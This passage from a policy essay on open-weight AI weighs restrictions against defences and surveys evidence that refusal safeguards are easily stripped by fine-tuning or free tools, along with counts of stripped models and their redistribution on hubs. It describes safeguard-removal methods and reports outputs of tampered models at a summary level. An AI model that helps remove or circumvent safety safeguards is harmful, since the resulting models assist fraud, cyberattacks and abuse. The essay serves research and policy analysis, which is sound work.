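American prosecutors have mostly pursued the images and the people who share them. In a federal case in Wisconsin, they charged a man with making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. In February 2025 the judge dismissed a charge of possessing the images at home, because of a 1969 Supreme Court decision protecting private possession of obscene material, but allowed the production and distribution charges to proceed. Later that month, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries against users of a site that sold access to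 AI-generated abuse material for a small online payment.

The number of videos rose sharply despite licences, removals and arrests. Enforcement may still have had some effect, since video generators improved enormously over the same period and nobody knows how many videos people would have made without it. But it is hard to argue that these measures have brought the problem under control.

### Whether users just go somewhere else

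Critics say enforcement moves people to private copies and less careful hubs. Civitai's ban on models of real people gives them some support. In July 2025, two months after the ban took effect, 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

But many more didn't reappear on Hugging Face. Shortly before the ban, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had counted nearly 35,000 public models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. If the two counts are roughly comparable, about one in seven had turned up on Hugging Face by July. Others may have moved to private groups, available only to people who knew whom to ask. Supporters see that as a success, because most people who make a fake nude of a classmate are not experts and might give up if it took more than a few clicks.

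The argument is much weaker for people with a strong motive. Someone who has spent months planning an attack will spend another afternoon looking for a model, and foreign hubs make the search easier. Alibaba's hub, ModelScope, carries many of the same models as Hugging Face, and an American or European order to remove a model wouldn't automatically apply there.

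## The case for leaving open weights unrestricted and strengthening defences

If people with a strong motive will find a copy of a dangerous model anyway, governments could concentrate on protecting their targets. Supporters of this approach would let developers publish weights freely and put public effort into patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and catching fraud. Some accept that open weights can cause harm. In the supporters' best-known statement, an open letter from July 2026, technology companies admit that developers lose control of weights on release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

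### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and start-ups in America and Europe were already moving to Chinese models.

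On 20 July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, officials had considered several measures, including putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off access for Americans without a licence. Colleagues who wanted light regulation had blocked all of these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

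Over the next few days, officials complained more about theft than about safety. They accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Techdirt reports doubts about the accusation because Fable 5 had been available so briefly. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration still defended open weights in general. In the same week, British and American government testers found that K3's cyber abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

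Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defended distillation as a normal technique. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic refused to sign and published its own position on 27 July.

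Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia gains when companies run models on their own machines, because those companies, unlike Google and Amazon, have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's. The signatories' commercial interests deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic's.

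The government did not follow the July threats with a general ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework for the federal reviews contains an explicit statement that it should not be read as restricting open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

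Officials have taken narrower steps. An order from the Department of Homeland Security, dated the same day as the letter but published only in October, requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's. The Senate's draft defence bill would keep ten Chinese developers' models, and models derived from them, out of the Defense Department. The November rule on rented chips makes new Chinese models harder to train, but American companies can still use the existing ones.

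### Who a restriction binds

A ban on using a model mostly affects people who obey it. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

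In *The open weight paradox*, Gomes warns that restrictions push people towards unsupervised providers. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is fairly weak support, because an employee who uses a prohibited chatbot is very different from a criminal who needs a model with its safeguards removed.

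The argument works well against bans on use, which have to be enforced on everyone with a computer, but much less well against required testing before publication, which has to be enforced only on the developer. The developer is usually an identifiable company, although it may be based in another country, such as China.

### Access for defenders and researchers

Security staff often need the same help from AI as attackers. After someone broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 analysed it instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web. Nvidia then launched a 37-member alliance for open security tools and cited the incident as a reason for founding it.

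Closed providers can relax their refusals for customers they trust. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected organisations early access to cyber models. But a small company that discovers a break-in can't wait for a provider to approve its application. Some organisations also can't send their data to an outside provider. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models.

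Open weights also help safety research. China Unicom could repair DeepSeek's models and publish the results only because DeepSeek had released the weights, and developing the tamper-resistance method TAR required a Meta model that could be altered. These benefits don't establish the signatories' larger claim that openness makes AI safer overall. The attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 as well. Anthropic says it seems at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more.

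### Dependence on a few companies

The signatories call a small number of closed providers "single points of failure". The Fable order, for example, cut off every customer at once. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July the White House was also choosing which companies could use the newest models, though an official denied that it approved releases. A company with its own copy of a model could have kept working throughout.

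However, the best open-weight models also come from a small number of companies, most of them Chinese. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warn that American businesses could become dependent on them, much as rural telephone companies once depended on Huawei. Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions of its own that could cover open-weight models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Under such restrictions, a customer would keep its existing copy but might not get the next version. Open weights therefore protect customers much better against a sudden cut-off than against gradually falling behind.

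Techdirt warns of the same dependence but blames restrictions for it, arguing that developers who can't build on American open models will build on foreign ones. Critics and supporters of Chinese models can therefore agree on funding better American ones, which is the House report's first recommendation.

### Countries with few chips

Gomes reports in *The open weight paradox* that only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres that anyone can rent), and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. Most governments can't train a capable model, but they can download a small open-weight one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language and laws without sending citizens' data abroad.

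One objection is that AI is becoming so cheap that poorer countries can simply buy it. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes answers that these countries would still be using a foreign service, however cheap, and that training hasn't become cheap in the same way.

This is a strong reason not to restrict small, ordinary models. It applies less to the few models that might fail a test for dangerous capabilities, especially one like Kimi K3, which is far too large for an ordinary server. Gomes would still impose controls, by putting safeguards in the chips. He accepts that the same features make open weights both useful to poorer countries and risky.

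### Marginal risk

Almost any model can help somebody do harm, and so can a search engine. To judge a release, one should count only the harm that it adds, which people in this debate call its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes everything people could do with closed models, older open models, the web and existing tools. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 attempted attacks would succeed without a new model and 11 would succeed with it. The release adds one successful attack, even if all 11 successful attackers used the model.

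It is hard to choose what "without it" means. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu) could build complete cyber exploits by itself. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, it did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards institute NIST called Z.ai's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

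Z.ai's model added a lot to what an ordinary criminal could get, though little to what the most capable models could already do. Mythos Preview could do the same work, but Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. Anyone could download Z.ai's model and pay a few thousand dollars to have its safeguards removed.

For crime, the second comparison seems right, because the question is what the likely attackers can use. A spy agency with its own models might gain nothing from the same release. A regulator would have to set the comparison in advance, or developers would choose whichever suits them.

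### Using the capability lag to prepare

Defences outside the model work whichever model an attacker has. A bank can delay an unusual transfer and ring the customer on a number it already holds, which helps whether a person or a machine wrote the fraudulent message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and find out who is buying, though this works only if nearly every supplier takes part.

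In cybersecurity, the main defence is to find and fix holes before attackers use them. Because open models trail closed ones, defenders can get a head start:

1. A developer builds a closed model that is unusually good at finding security holes.
2. It gives access to the companies that maintain important software.
3. Those companies find the holes and write patches.
4. Their customers install the patches.
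5. An open-weight model with the same ability appears, and attackers find fewer holes left.

The plan works if defenders can find a hole, write the patch and install it within the lag. If the lag is five months, as in the Z.ai example, a company that takes one month to find a hole and two to write and test the patch leaves its customers two months to install it. A web browser updates itself within days, but a hospital scanner or a factory controller may go unpatched for years, so its owner would need other protection, such as keeping it off the internet.

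Governments can shorten these steps. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. But the House Homeland Security Committee describes a discouraging case from South Korea. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial firms in a matter of days. According to public reports, they used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Large banks have more money for security than most organisations, so smaller ones may do worse.

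There is also a tension in the industry's case, because defenders have a head start only when the best models are closed and their developers let defenders use them first. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says the world needs "frontier open models" as well, but if an open model reached the frontier first, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. A developer could avoid this by giving defenders the weights some months before publishing them, but that would be a temporary restriction.

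### Why biology may favour attackers

A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and then injected into each person. Anthropic supports its warning about slow defences with the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines came exceptionally fast but still reached the public almost a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The capability lag is too short for even that pace, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus that an attacker hasn't made yet.

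The July letter doesn't address this, because its arguments about defence concern only cybersecurity. The best available response is to build defences that work even when the pathogen is unknown. DNA screening could stop some attackers from getting the DNA they need. Stockpiled masks, cleaner indoor air and routine sewage testing would also help against a natural pandemic, so governments have good reason to pay for them anyway. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which a downloaded model can't fully supply.

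These measures are worth having, but most countries would need years to put them in place, and a developer could publish a dangerous model next month. The case for unrestricted weights is therefore strongest for fraud, where existing checks work whichever model a fraudster uses, and reasonable for cyberattacks on systems that people can patch quickly. For pandemic weapons, the argument against unrestricted weights is stronger, at least until the defences exist, because one mistake could kill millions of people.

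Strengthening defences works poorly against sexual images of children for another reason. Police and websites can find and remove images that people share, but someone running a model on a home computer can make them unnoticed, and children have no equivalent of a software patch to stop others from using their likeness.

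## Do safeguards survive modification?

If a model's safeguards stayed in place after release, governments would have less need to choose between restricting weights and strengthening outside defences. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The relevant measure is therefore tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

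People remove safeguards either by training the model further on examples of the behaviour they want or by altering its weights or internal activity directly. Either method can damage the model's other abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made one of Alibaba's Qwen models as harmful as they could, regardless of side effects, and its score on a general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state will comply with almost any request but probably can't help much. If removing safeguards always did this much damage, refusals would be a fairly good safeguard for open weights.

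### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Attackers can usually avoid that drawback. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Five were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team altered the models in nine ways: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and one method that disturbs a model's internal activity while it runs.

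For each combination of model and method, they searched 40 variations for the most harmful result. They rejected any version that lost more than a tenth of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

An automatic judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, with higher scores if the model complied and if the answer was specific and convincing. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 in its worst case. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, although one of them, a Mistral chat model, had already scored 0.64 before tampering.

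These scores show that the models had mostly stopped refusing. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were, because the judge doesn't try out the instructions, and a small model can give a specific, convincing answer that is wrong.

Hardening achieved little. The Llama version protected by TAR, which trains against simulated attackers, had a worst-case score only 0.12 below the ordinary version's 0.88. It also scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 45 per cent for the ordinary version.

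The team itself also applied seven defences to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, and the attacks still worked. Defences did better when the team weakened the attack. One called Booster, once tuned for the purpose, lowered a Qwen model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Hardening may therefore stop a weaker attack, but no defence in the study withstood a full-strength one.

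Larger models were no safer. Under one kind of malicious fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. Hossain and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they tested no larger models. They also tested only safeguards that work by refusal, so the benchmark doesn't measure what happens to a model that never learned the dangerous material.

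### From the safety gap to the models of 2026

An older study helps to explain why size matters. In July 2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a simple measure of what refusals were holding back:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on risky subjects that the model gets right. The compliance rate is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model answers. Suppose a small model gets 40 per cent of the questions right and a large one 80 per cent, and removal raises compliance from 10 to 95 per cent in both. The gap is 0.34 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one.

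Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with size in Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion. This would be expected if larger models know more and refusals only hide that knowledge. The measure is crude, since a model that guesses on four-option questions gets a quarter of them right. The models tested are also now well behind the best. But the trend suggests that removing refusals becomes more dangerous as models improve, even if it gets no easier.

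Removing safeguards has also become easier. It used to take time and deep expertise, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In May 2026 the Financial Times used publicly available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The newspaper and the safety group Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about spreading a poisonous gas indoors, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which carried the report, adds that the software's author claimed to have stripped Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the technique was a known challenge for all open models.

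The newspaper's tests weren't a controlled experiment, and the report doesn't give the models' scores on ordinary tasks afterwards. In a pilot study, the group Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, two of which had already lost their safety training. Those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which published the results in July 2026. Across all 27, about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Safety training clearly had some effect, but it didn't prevent all harmful answers.

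The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that people have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but that removal at this scale is uncertain and often makes the model worse. When the article appeared, nobody outside Moonshot knew how hard it would be to remove refusals from the larger Kimi K3.

Removing Kimi K3's safeguards hardly matters for cyberattacks, because they blocked little to begin with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the intact safeguards didn't stop K3 from trying to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one attempt out of ten, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

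In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that malicious users can strip out safety features. It argues that the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because fine-tuning and running such models takes a lot of computing and skill. That is a real barrier, but only one group has to overcome it. Tse and colleagues also point out that a single altered version can then reach many users.

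### Why defences do better in their developers' own tests

Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps.

The gap can arise without dishonesty, because developers test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and attackers can use others. Other researchers have overturned the original conclusions about TAR just by changing details such as the random seed or the fine-tuning data. Benchmark conclusions can also change. An early abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defence, but the published version concludes that current defences largely fail.

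The simplest change an attacker can make is to train the model for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran the same attack on each at three strengths. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. On Llama 3.1, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the strongest attack. The undefended model scored 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after that much training.

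One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, which never scored above 0.07. Before any attack, the protected model averaged about 43 per cent on four general tests, compared with 66 per cent without the defence. In some other runs, the attack succeeded only by making the model less capable, which counts as a partial success for the defender. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and for a limited length, so VAA might still fail in a repeat run or a longer attack.

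They attribute the erosion to timing, because the developer has to commit to a defence before release and the attacker then decides how long to train. Each defence they examined protects the model against limited changes or a short simulated attack, but a real attacker can go further. *TamperTest*, another 2026 benchmark, addresses this by measuring safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which makes it easy to recognise a defence that merely delays the attack.

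Making an attacker run a few thousand more training steps adds little protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone who has already found the data, rented the machine and got the first hundred steps to work won't give up because the job needs a few thousand more.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Filters for toxic content can't catch such data, because it contains none. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school-level maths problems substantially weakened the safety of a Google model and a Meta model, though less than harmful data did.

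Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference. The ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. When harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards, the loss is usually partial, and the model still refuses many harmful requests.

Researchers still disagree about why training on maths problems should affect refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that refusal depends on a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this mechanism. This would also explain why safety can often be restored afterwards. Other researchers blame a small number of unusual training examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work in which researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's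 internal representations, and found that training on them made the model less safe.

Chance also affects whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five models fine-tuned in the same way on the same data and finds that their harmfulness varied, so a developer who finds one fine-tune safe can't assume the next will be. The same study fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on an ordinary set of instructions. The model still refused a lot, but one of its answers was a threat to kill someone for voting, which a test that only counts refusals would have missed.

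For ordinary derivatives, accidental loss of safeguards matters more than deliberate removal. People who download a model with its safeguards removed usually know it, since uploaders tend to advertise the change. But a model that lost some of its refusals while being fine-tuned for coding looks like any other coding model. Its developer tested its coding and its customers chose it for coding, so neither had a reason to test anything else. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, because organisations reuse other people's fine-tunes without repeating the safety training, and often without knowing exactly how the supplier trained them.

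Accidental loss of safeguards is also much easier to fix, because nobody is working against the repair. The modifier can mix some safety examples into the training data, and a hub or host could ask to see the results of a standard safety test. Even a weak defence may help against accidental loss. One of the hardened Llama models in *TamperBench* resisted malicious tampering almost no better than the ordinary version, but after harmless fine-tuning its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version.

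### Refusal compared with missing knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the developer kept that knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which should take longer.

The best evidence that the effect of filtering pre-training data survives modification comes from the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on scientific text about risky biology for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning throughout, which made filtering more than ten times as durable as the best methods applied after pre-training. The team also trained models on deliberately false biology to strengthen the effect, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

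In absolute terms this is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and its 300 million tokens were about 0.06 per cent of the text used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used ready-made documents from a project costing over $200,000, the same documents behind their filter's list of key terms. Assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise, though nobody knows how good that material would have to be.

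Filtering scored much lower in a newer experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried adding suppression, periodically adjusting the weights during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

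| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Filtering alone lasted for only about 100,000 tokens, far short of the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from how performance was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used questions with specific answers. The models were also much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 300 million tokens as a general property of filtered models.

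The last column of the table is more encouraging, because suppression helped more in larger models and did little harm to general ability. But the best result, 2.09 million tokens, is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pre-training text. Nobody has shown that the trend continues in models a hundred times larger.

Filtering has to be thorough to work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that for gpt-oss, OpenAI reused its existing filters for dangerous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, after training both to stop refusing. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the cut seems to have had no substantial effect.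 This is not very surprising, since a model can still learn about a virus from half as much material.

Removing the refusals from gpt-oss was easy by comparison. Wallace and colleagues reduced its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its other abilities.

Filtering training data works less well on behaviour than on knowledge, and Casper and colleagues report that it has also failed for some narrower scientific topics. It may work less well on behaviour partly because a model needs some exposure to bad conduct to recognise it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could leave a model too naive to notice when someone was using it maliciously. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to trick, though they doubt that filtering out precise technical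 knowledge has the same effect.

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models use dangerous information that an attacker supplies. They wrote 1,000 questions about risky biology and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the passages this way, but no combination of defences survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

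How much this weakens filtering depends on what the model adds. Someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model's help. The greater worry is a model that searches for papers by itself, judges which ones matter and combines them for a novice. Human experts are better at that than beginners, so a model with no background in virology may also do it badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

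Biology models face a similar difficulty. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers have since improved some of the model's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Filtering protects a model less when an attacker can easily obtain the removed data.

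Cyberattacks remain the hardest kind of misuse to prevent by filtering training data. A developer can remove most dangerous virology from a coding model's training data without customers noticing, but removing material on how software fails would make the model noticeably worse at coding.

### The result that would change the verdict

On present evidence, refusals don't survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. Gaps in a model's knowledge last longer, but nobody knows how much longer in a large model. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether the refusals in a frontier open-weight model can be removed. Developers rarely publish the results of such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of malicious fine-tuning before release.

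The verdict would change if an attack failed on a model of current size, with hundreds of billions of parameters, whose developer had filtered the training data thoroughly. The attackers would have to be outsiders who chose their methods after seeing the weights. They would need a large budget (Wallace and colleagues assumed at least a million dollars of computing) and permission to give the model scientific papers and a search tool. If they kept training until the model had lost a tenth of its general ability, and it still gave a novice no meaningful help with a pathogen, the developer could reasonably claim that the safeguard survives modification. The same attack would also have to succeed on an unfiltered model of similar ability, to show that the attackers were competent.

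## Can modified models be traced and removed?

People can strip the refusals from most open-weight models, so some enforcement has to happen afterwards, by finding the stripped copies and taking them down. To do this, a hub must be able to tell what a file is and where it came from.

### The supply of stripped models

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for stripped models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, which produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30 per cent as false matches. Most of the rest were either original stripped models (3,471) or compressed copies of them (8,164), about 2.4 copies for each original.

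Producers made about 89 originals a month until the end of October 2025. In November, a free tool automated the work, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The tool accounted for at least 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. About a fifth of all originals carried no sign of how their makers had stripped them, so the tool may be responsible for nearly the whole increase.

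The team also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a stripped model. It classed 411, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Most of the applications were obscure. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of roughly seven each.

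These counts have several weaknesses. The sorting relied on a single pass by one AI model, and the team didn't compare its decisions with human judgements or measure its error rate. The search mostly found models whose uploaders advertised the lack of safeguards, and it left out Alibaba's ModelScope, private collections and direct downloads. The figures count repositories, the pages where a hub stores models, so two repositories may hold the same weights. The study is good evidence that production rose steeply, but its totals could be well off in either direction.

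An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), provides a partial check. It found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts by September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have had their safeguards removed. But the 20 that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80.0 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for five unmodified models. GPT-5 judged these answers too, and its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 per cent of 300 sampled cases.

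Sokhansanj also counted downloads, which 10a Labs didn't report. The whole collection of stripped models had 43.1 million, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. Stripped models are easy to find but make up a small share of downloads.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, say the biggest barrier to studying stripped models is finding them at scale. They started with a small set of known examples and used the connections between models to identify about 11,000. A hub could use a similar method to find stripped models that their uploaders don't advertise.

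### Why deleting an original leaves its copies

After a producer uploads a stripped model, other people publish compressed versions under their own accounts, and some of these end up on other sites. 10a Labs found that other accounts had made about 1,800 compressed copies from one producer's 192 originals. If Hugging Face deleted all 192, the copies would stay up unless somebody found and deleted them too.

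Removing one modified model can leave others from the same uploader online. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that had been stripped of its refusals and that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one and left others. Its policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a general-purpose model without refusals doesn't clearly break that rule.

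Announcing a removal in advance gives people time to save copies. When the image-model hub Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, it gave uploaders a short period before deleting anything. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, so many of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face because users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord.

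Some people are also building systems without a central hub. One peer-to-peer site offers models through links that it says "can never be taken down", because users fetch the files from one another's computers. AI-Radar (2026) reports that the makers of another such network were reacting to fears that governments would restrict what hubs could carry. Both can carry ordinary models as easily as stripped ones. The files aren't quite as permanent as advertised, since each one disappears when the last person stops sharing it. A popular stripped model will probably last for years, but an obscure one may not.

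### Whether a few redistributors are the weak point

10a Labs suggests that this supply chain is most concentrated at the redistributors, the accounts that compress other people's stripped models and upload them again. It counted at least 1,055 producers of stripped models, 61 per cent of whom had published only one. There were also at least 1,011 redistributors, but three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and three accounts would be easier to deal with than a thousand.

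But an account responsible for a large share of the copies may still be easy to replace. Compressing a model is routine work, and the largest redistributor runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public. If it closed, its users could ask someone else.

One of the three accounts, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the team had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't report how many. That number would be the best available test of whether closing accounts makes the models harder to find. If most of the 936 were still easy to find a few months later, closing the other two accounts would probably achieve little.

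Sokhansanj found that downloads were also concentrated, with the top five accounts serving 60.6 per cent of tracked downloads and the top 20 serving 85.8 per cent. However, compressed models made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories but only 10.1 per cent of the downloads. If these figures are right, most people who download a stripped model take an uncompressed version, and shutting down the redistributors would hardly affect them.

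The 10.1 per cent is probably too low, though. The account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor alone had 21.5 per cent of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Sokhansanj treated any repository without compression labels as uncompressed, so the method must have missed many compressed copies.

Closing accounts can also remove many harmless models. The third-largest redistributor had uploaded more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were copies of stripped models. Deleting the account would remove about 70 ordinary models for every stripped one.

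The sites that store the files look like a better place to act. Among the GitHub applications, 43 per cent mentioned one registry, which lets people install a model on their own machine with a single command, and 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, as that registry matured and several months before production of stripped models rose sharply. Convenience seems to matter more to these programmers than how many models exist. If a registry checked every upload, the check would also cover anyone who replaced a banned redistributor.

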